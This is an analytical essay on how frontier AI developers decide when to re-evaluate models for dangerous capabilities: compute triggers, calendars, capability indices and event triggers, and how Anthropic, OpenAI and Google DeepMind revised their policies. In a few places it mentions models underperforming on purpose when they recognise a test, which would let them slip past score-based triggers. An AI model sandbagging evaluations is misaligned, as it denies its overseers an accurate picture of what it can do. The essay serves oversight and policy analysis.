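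Tools supply what a model lacks, such as exact arithmetic, recent information or the ability to run a program. A scaffold called LATS has a model propose several next steps, run its own code, reflect on what went wrong and continue from the most promising attempt. With LATS, and without further training, GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 on a coding test, although GPT-4 was trained with roughly ten times as much compute.

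Newer reasoning models also gain from tools. *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7 per cent with tools on a test of expertise in 100 fields, over 3 points more than without them.

For some tasks, compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Davidson and colleagues describe an agent that Boiko and colleagues built from several copies of GPT-4 and laboratory equipment. It searched the web for procedures, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot, and synthesized several substances. No amount of training compute would let a language model do this without equipment, so no increase in compute is equivalent to adding the equipment. The same problem affects any effective-compute measure that converts performance into training compute.

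OpenAI's deep research is a system based on o3 that searches and reads the web. According to METR, OpenAI judged that versions without safeguards were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning can have a large effect when the examples are unusually good. Google researchers made Minerva by fine-tuning the language model PaLM on scientific papers. Ordinary text-cleaning programs often delete mathematical symbols, so the researchers wrote one that kept them. On the hardest mathematics tests, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had taken 67 times as much compute to train as the 8-billion-parameter PaLM. On easier tests, the gain was equivalent to about a fivefold increase in training compute. Davidson and colleagues think such enhancements often carry over to other subjects,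 and suggest that a developer could train an answer-checker on instructions for biological experiments, as others had done for mathematics.

Distillation can bring similar gains. Microsoft trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on detailed explanations from two stronger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, though Davidson and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT took about ten times as much compute to train (range 4 to 24 times).

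Two models from 2025 show that reasoning ability can pass to a student model in the same way. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* describes how Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on data from OpenAI's o3-mini, then added a reinforcement-learning stage that took less than 0.01 per cent of its pretraining compute. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Its reinforcement learning took less than 1 per cent of its pretraining compute, and its benchmark scores were comparable to o1's and R1's.

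If the teacher is the developer's own model and has had a full evaluation, a student that remains less capable than the teacher is unlikely to have unexpected dangerous capabilities. The risk is greater when the teacher belongs to another company, because the developer could then acquire capabilities well beyond those of its own reference model with almost no increase in its own compute.

Ord describes how a model might surpass its teacher. The developer gives a model a lot of inference compute, trains a new version to produce equally good answers without it, and then repeats the process with the new version. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way, starting from random play. Its final version was rated 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055 when it did not, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Ord cautions that no AI company has yet shown that the method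 works for language models, and that its gains may level off quickly. If it worked, each round might take much less time than a new pretraining run, and much of the compute would go to generating answers.

### Would counting post-training compute repair the trigger?

An obvious fix is to count post-training operations too, as European and Californian law already do. Whether this helps depends on how much reinforcement learning the reference model had. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, roughly 20 per cent of its base model's pretraining compute. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for this training in o3 as in o1, and released o3 only four months later. Ord reports that by July 2025 xAI appeared to have used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

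The table shows how a combined count responds if pretraining stays the same and only reinforcement learning grows.

| Reinforcement learning in the reference model, as a share of pretraining | Growth in the total if reinforcement learning grows tenfold | Growth in reinforcement learning needed for a 4x trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.09x | 304x |
| 10 per cent | 1.8x | 34x |
| 20 per cent | 2.5x | 19x |
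| 100 per cent | 5.5x | 7x |

In the first row, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute barely changes the total, so the trigger does not fire during the period when expanding reinforcement learning takes the least compute. The same increase easily sets off the trigger in the last row.

Ord's estimates suggest that by then the trigger would fire too readily. He calculates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. At that rate, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is equivalent to about a 2.2x increase in pretraining. The same tenfold increase would multiply a combined count by 1.09 for the model in the first row and by 5.5 for the model in the last.

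Ord calls the conversion an educated guess, and it depends heavily on a few charts from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning can also let a model do tasks that no amount of inference compute would have made possible. If Epoch AI is right, each operation now yields more capability than Ord assumed, and a count of operations would not reflect the change.

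Counting post-training compute will matter more as its share grows. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that increases in reinforcement-learning compute are producing major gains in capability. Once reinforcement-learning compute reaches the scale of the largest training runs, Epoch AI expects it to grow only as fast as total training compute, at about 4x a year. A trigger set at a fourfold increase in combined pre-training and post-training compute would then fire about once a year.

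A developer would also have to decide which compute to count. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, so excluding that step would leave out much of the compute. It is less clear whether a student model's total should include the compute its teacher used to write the training examples, or the compute used in the many experiments that developers run to find good problems and rewards.

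Outsiders would find the combined total harder to estimate than pretraining alone. Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* assumes that chips deliver 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed during pretraining but only 5 to 20 per cent during reinforcement learning. Even an outsider who knew exactly how many chips a company used for reinforcement learning, and for how long, could be uncertain about the number of operations by a factor of four, which is as large as the trigger multiple.

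A trigger that counts training operations misses capability gains from better prompts, new tools or extra inference after training. Ord considers a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ instead of 10²⁶ operations, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. He concedes that this would make the rule more complex and less clear-cut. The lower threshold would cover more models, but it would not show when one of them had improved.

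Effective compute could cover most of these gains if the developer measured the performance of the finished system, with its tools and ample inference compute. Testers would have to extend Anthropic's pretraining measure by post-training each checkpoint and attaching the tools before every screening, which is much of the work the trigger is meant to postpone. The measurement could also be too low, because a model may underperform when it recognises it is being tested.

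### Why Anthropic used a calendar

Anthropic used the six-month clause as a stopgap for gains made after pretraining, which it had no metric for. It was still researching how to include these gains in one overall measure, and its policy links to Davidson and colleagues' paper.

The compute-equivalent gain would put a new scaffold and a larger training run on the same scale, but estimates of it vary too much between tests to serve as the missing metric, and nobody knows how to combine them. Davidson and colleagues also did not measure how fast the total gain grows each year. They listed that as future work and said it would help developers set safety buffers.

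The six-month clause avoids these problems because it requires no measurement, nobody can dispute that six months have passed, and it also covers techniques discovered outside the company. However, it allows the same time whether progress is fast or slow. Anthropic's estimate of threefold gains a year implies a gain of about 1.7x in six months, whereas reasoning training gave a gain of roughly 10x in one step. If a similar method appeared a month after a full evaluation, the old result would stand for another five months unless the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered a test sooner.

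### Small updates that add up

Developers often improve a model through a series of small updates. Suppose a developer fully evaluates a model and then releases five updates, each raising effective compute by 1.4x.

| Update | Growth since the previous release | Growth since the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Second | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| Third | 1.4x | 2.7x |
| Fourth | 1.4x | 3.8x |
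| Fifth | 1.4x | 5.4x |

A 4x trigger fires at the fifth update if it counts from the reference model, but never fires if it counts from the previous release. Anthropic's policy counted from the reference model, while OpenAI's beta framework did not specify which model to count from.

The developer should also compare the fifth update directly with the reference model on the same tests. If it measured each update against the one before and multiplied the results, small errors would build up. Five gains of 1.4x, each measured as 1.3x, multiply to only 3.7x, and the trigger would not fire.

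The six-month limit may prompt a re-evaluation before the compute trigger does. If updates come every six weeks, the fourth arrives after 24 weeks and brings the model to 3.8x. The six-month limit then passes before the fifth update sets off the compute trigger at 30 weeks. With monthly updates, the compute trigger fires first, after five months.

Even with the right reference model, a plain count of operations can miss gains from better tools, better prompts and short rounds of fine-tuning. If each of five updates added 3 per cent to the operations, the total would be 1.16 times the reference, and only the six-month limit would require a full evaluation.

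## What has replaced compute triggers, and does it work better?

All four developers that adopted a growth multiple have since dropped it. OpenAI removed its twofold rule in April 2025, and Google DeepMind left its sixfold interval out of the second version of its framework. Anthropic and Naver followed in 2026.

| Developer | Last version with a multiple | What prompts a new assessment instead |
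|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Beta framework, until 15 April 2025 | A new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address |
| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0 | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, until 24 February 2026 | A public Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model |
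| Naver | 2024 version, until 2026 | An impact assessment before launch and evaluations after it |

Under OpenAI's rule, a planned deployment triggers testing, rather than growth since an earlier model. The rule covers every frontier model OpenAI intends to release, and any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's own staff will use it. OpenAI runs automated tests on each of these systems before deployment, and sets in advance the score on each test that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then accepts the result or orders a "deep dive", which can include expert testers or laboratory studies. Because the automated tests run before every such deployment, they no longer need a separate trigger, and GPT-5 would qualify for them however little compute OpenAI had used to train it.

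OpenAI promises less testing during training. It selects a checkpoint for assessment only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Compute probably still matters, since forecasting an unfinished model's abilities requires knowing how large the training run will be. But the forecasters decide whether to test at all, whereas the twofold rule would have required four rounds of testing in the sixteen-week run.

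Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, relies mainly on the calendar. A Risk Report describes the company's models on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It gives their evaluation results and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Every publicly deployed model is in scope. Internal models are in scope if they could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage, or of automating AI research, than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis in these cases:

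- It publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish.

The EU's Code of Practice still allows training compute as a trigger. Measure 1.2 lets signatories choose their own trigger points for light evaluations, so one could test after a fourfold rise in compute and another could test every month. Whatever they choose, Measure 7.6 requires them to keep their reports to the AI Office up to date.

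### The reasons developers gave

OpenAI's version 2 says that advances in reasoning let the company release better models more often, "without as much training as the previous paradigm". It concludes that OpenAI needs automated tests that keep pace with its releases, and occasional deep dives to check that those tests are sound. The reasoning advances also count against a twofold compute trigger, which depends on developers using much more training to get better models.

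Anthropic gave broader reasons for rewriting its policy. It had found capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

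That delay is a problem for any trigger. If a 4x trigger fires every six months and a convincing study takes nine months, the study always describes an old model. Firing the trigger more often would not help, because the evaluation is the slowest step.

Anthropic's other main argument was that if it paused to put safeguards in place while others continued, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. These arguments help explain why Anthropic loosened the consequences of a test result, but not why it stopped using a fourfold rise in effective compute to decide when to test.

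Naver gave a more direct explanation in its press release, which said it would replace its single performance-based criterion with separate criteria for context, use case and impact.

### How Anthropic's trigger disappeared

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines how openly developers describe changes to their safety policies. Zhu collected every available public version of the policies from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone reading the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

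Anthropic did not say in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had removed the 4x trigger, but it did give the new schedule of three to six months. Zhu treated that schedule as a weaker counterpart to the old rule and therefore classed the change as partially announced. An earlier round of coding had classed it as an unannounced removal.

The policy's changelog does not mention the trigger either. Its entry for version 3.0 calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. Williams and Freund discuss the lost commitment to pause, the new security standards and the revised risk categories in detail, but they also leave the trigger out of their list of changes. By contrast, the changelog entry from October 2024 gave both the old and the new time interval and explained why Anthropic had lengthened it.

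The omission was part of a wider pattern. Zhu counted 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Anthropic's account left out 27 of them and described another 31 only in general terms. Across the eight revisions for which a developer published some account, developers did not mention 30 per cent of material changes and described a further 34 per cent only in general terms. Revisions also tended to remove numbers from rules about triggers and thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold for AI research as progress substantially faster than in 2020 to 2024, "e.g. 2x", but its version 3.0 referred only to historical rates.

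Zhu's percentages are less certain than the finding about the trigger, which anyone can check by comparing the old policy with the announcement. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did both the initial and repeat coding, and only Zhu checked the codes by hand. The codes differed most often on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partially. Zhu also stresses that failing to mention a change is not evidence of intent to hide it.

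Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for five other revisions, but not for the change from version 2.2 to 3.0, where one would have shown readers that the 4x trigger was gone. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change to a safety policy is a sensible adaptation or a weakening. Dropping the trigger could have been either. There was a good case for replacing it, since it missed so many gains made after pretraining, but Anthropic did not make that case in public.

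### How much can change between Risk Reports?

At the average growth rate used earlier, effective compute rises 15-fold a year, so it roughly doubles in three months and grows 3.9x in six. A developer whose effective compute grew at that rate would publish a Risk Report about as often as the old trigger required an evaluation, or more often. The two rules differ more when progress is uneven.

Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the day it begins the sixteen-week run from the earlier examples. The 4x trigger would have required full evaluations after four weeks and sixteen weeks. Under version 3.4, no Risk Report is due until week 26. If staff start using the model in week 16 and the company decides two weeks later that the model poses significantly greater risks of automating research, the separate analysis is due around week 22, eighteen weeks after the first full evaluation would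 have begun under the 4x trigger.

Anthropic may well test the model much earlier, and it promises to put significant effort into investigating risks. But the new policy sets deadlines for publishing analyses, with no fixed interval for the tests behind them. If someone stole the weights in week 10, they would have a model trained with ten times the reference model's compute, and the policy would not yet have required Anthropic to analyse it.

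The gap can be wider for biology. The rule for internal models covers sabotage and automated research, but not chemical or biological weapons. An internal model that was much better at biology, but no more dangerous in other ways, would not need a separate analysis until Anthropic deployed it publicly.

Because each Risk Report covers only models deployed by a set date, a new model can also go unreported for months. Suppose one report covers models deployed by 1 July and comes out on 31 July, and the next comes out six months later. A model released on 2 July may not appear in a Risk Report until the end of January, almost seven months after its release. Anthropic would still publish a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, but it would need to publish a separate risk analysis only if it judged the model significantly more capable than the earlier ones.

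That comparison can also miss the combined effect of small updates. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly, including in a system card. In the earlier example of five small updates, if each came with such an analysis, each could look only slightly better than the last, whereas the old trigger would have fired at the fifth. The Risk Report deadline limits this problem, and each update would still get some scrutiny in its system card.

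A more basic weakness of a calendar is that if progress speeds up, models can improve more between evaluations. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly about the speed of progress, and it still uses effective compute. In the policy's example of normal progress, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows 9x. At twice that rate of progress, it would grow about 81x in a year.

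| Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time between 4x triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | 1.7x | 3x | 7.6 months |
| 15x | 2.0x | 3.9x | 6.1 months |
| 81x | 3x | 9x | 3.8 months |

A fixed deadline therefore allows the most change between reports when progress is fastest. Anthropic could respond by publishing every three months, and a large enough jump would require a separate analysis. But in both cases, someone at the company would first have to notice that progress had accelerated.

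### Can developers wait until they see a jump?

Google DeepMind's rule depends on the company noticing a meaningful new capability or a material increase in performance. By then, the model may already be dangerous. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. They also think that learning from accidents, as older industries did, may be inadequate when some harms could be irreversible. Both arguments count against re-evaluating only after visible evidence appears, unless the developer sets the alert well below the dangerous level.

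In the sixteen-week run, waiting for new capabilities to appear could delay evaluation results by four weeks. With a fourfold compute trigger, the first results arrive after eight weeks. Suppose a developer that watches for new capabilities instead sees a large improvement only in its week-eight tests. A full evaluation would then end in week twelve, at twelve times the reference compute. The model's compute would have grown by half during the delay.

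But that comparison assumes that the improvement came from extra pretraining. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Grok 4, a developer watching test scores would have noticed the improvement late, and one watching only the number of operations would have missed it. OpenAI's rule avoids most of this problem for finished models because it requires testing each one before release, whether or not anyone has seen a jump.

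It is also hard to decide when an improvement is large enough to require re-evaluation. OpenAI's policy refers to a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold, Google DeepMind's to "meaningful" capabilities and Anthropic's to a "significantly" more capable model. Stelling and colleagues found that developers often use such discretionary language for important actions, which limits what outsiders can check and may also limit enforcement. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own published frameworks, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. An investigator with a developer's records could show that it had promised to test at 4x compute and tested at 6x, but would find it much harder to show that the developer had misjudged a "plausible chance".

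### Setting a number for capability

A developer could replace these adjectives with a number by basing the trigger on a capability index such as Epoch AI's, on which the best available model's score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If effective compute grows 15-fold in the same time, the equivalent of a fourfold increase is

15 × ln 4 / ln 15 ≈ 7.7 points

Suppose the count starts with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and restarts each time the best model from any company gains another 7.7 points. The trigger then fires in September 2024, March 2025, November 2025 and April 2026.

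The first gap lasts eighteen months because few models in that period were much better than GPT-4. A six-month calendar would have required three rounds of testing in that time. The first alarm comes in the month OpenAI introduced o1, whose improvement owed little to extra training compute. The last three gaps average about six months, as the formula for 4x triggers predicts, but this doesn't independently support the method, because the conversion to 7.7 points already assumes how fast the index rises.

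The conversion between compute and index points is doubtful. Meta's Llama 3.1 models gained only about 4.8 points for each fourfold increase in compute. The conversion may give a higher figure because its estimate of 15x annual growth in effective compute leaves out post-training, which also raises index scores. If algorithms improve tenfold a year once post-training is included, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and a fourfold increase is worth only about 5.3 points.

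The choice of threshold matters for individual developers. A trigger set at 4.8 points would have fired for all five of the large improvements considered earlier. At 7.7 points, it would have fired for Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-5, but not for Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over its predecessor (7.5 points) was almost the same as Grok 4's (7.8 points).

A difference of 0.3 points is much smaller than the likely error. A standard error of 1.5 points in each model's score is plausible, given that one Llama model's score differs by more than 3 points between editions of the index. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between two models is then about 2.1 points. A 7.7-point trigger would miss a true gain of 10 points about 14 per cent of the time, and a true gain of 5 points would set it off about 10 per cent of the time. Lowering the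 trigger to 5 points would cut the chance of missing a 10-point gain to about 1 per cent, but it would cause more false alarms, because half of all true 5-point gains would lead to a full evaluation.

A developer could also choose the number without converting it to compute. Epoch AI roughly equates 5 points with a doubling of task length, which is easier to relate to danger than a multiple of operations and gives a reason to choose 5.

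### When the tests stop discriminating

Any trigger based on scores fails once models approach the top of the test. Mertens and colleagues' results imply that a fourfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.48. With the same increase in log-odds on a 200-question exam, a model that starts at 50 per cent would gain about 24 correct answers, while one that starts at 95 per cent would gain fewer than four, which is hard to distinguish from chance. If 3 per cent of the answer key is wrong, the stronger model may not appear to improve at all.

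Anthropic's biology tests illustrate a different result of saturation. Once models pass nearly every quick test, the tests flag every new model. This is safer than flagging none, but staff can no longer use the results to decide which new model needs closer attention. The developer then has to write harder tests or rely on slow studies, and each new set of tests makes comparison with older models more difficult unless staff retest those models too.

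Adding harder benchmarks to a combined index can postpone saturation. The index can also hide the abilities that matter most, as it did with GPT-5.5's hacking skills. A developer would need a separate trigger for each kind of danger, but the most relevant tests may have too few hard tasks, as AISI's hacking suite did.

A model could also avoid a trigger based on test scores by underperforming on purpose. OpenAI treats this as a research problem. If a model shows signs of it, the company plans to find a way to elicit its real ability or to use a conservative upper estimate of what it could have scored. A compute threshold doesn't have this weakness, because the model cannot change how much compute went into training it.

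### Comparing the triggers

The table compares the main kinds of trigger, each used alone. Event triggers include a planned release, the publication of weights, a new fine-tuning service and a serious incident.

| Trigger | Warning time | Blind spots | Cost | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, as a count of operations | Weeks or months, from the training plan | Better post-training, tools, prompts and inference | Very little to track; a full evaluation for each alarm | Usage of rented chips, but rarely the details of a run |
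| Calendar | Exact date known in advance | Any jump between dates | Steady, even when nothing has changed | Whether a dated report appeared on time |
| Capability | None until someone tests a checkpoint | Saturated or missing tests, weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance | Automated tests on each checkpoint, with several test suites to maintain | Scores, if auditors have the model and the tests |
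| Event | Long for a planned release, none for a theft or accident | Unreleased models and improvements made by users | Rises with the number of releases | Public releases, but few internal events |

Effective compute belongs with the compute count when a developer forecasts it, and with the capability triggers when a developer measures it from performance.

OpenAI relies so heavily on automation because event triggers require so much testing. A company that releases an update every six weeks has nearly nine releases a year. If each full evaluation took a month, its testers would be occupied for nearly nine months of the year, compared with about two months under a 4x trigger at average growth rates. Automated tests make event triggers practical, but the company then depends on those tests to identify which releases need a deep dive.

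A fixed deadline is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check. Anyone will be able to see if a Risk Report is late, whereas Anthropic never published the effective-compute figures needed to check whether it followed the 4x rule. Williams and Freund welcomed the inclusion of internal models and the promise to explain decisions to proceed, which no other frontier developer did in such a structured way. They also objected that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

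External review of the reports is limited. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the published version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. In other cases, readers can check that a report was published on time and assess its reasoning, but they depend on Anthropic for the evidence, which may come from weak tests.

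The new policies therefore do better than compute multiples on finished models that have improved through post-training. OpenAI tests such a model because the company is about to release it, and Anthropic has to analyse it if the improvement is significant. Neither company has published enough to show how many important changes these rules have caught or missed.

The replacements work less well for large models still in training, which can be worth stealing long before their developers are ready to release them. Under the old compute multiples, OpenAI and Anthropic knew before a training run began roughly when they would have to stop and test. Under their new policies, they rely on forecasts and judgement to decide when to do so.
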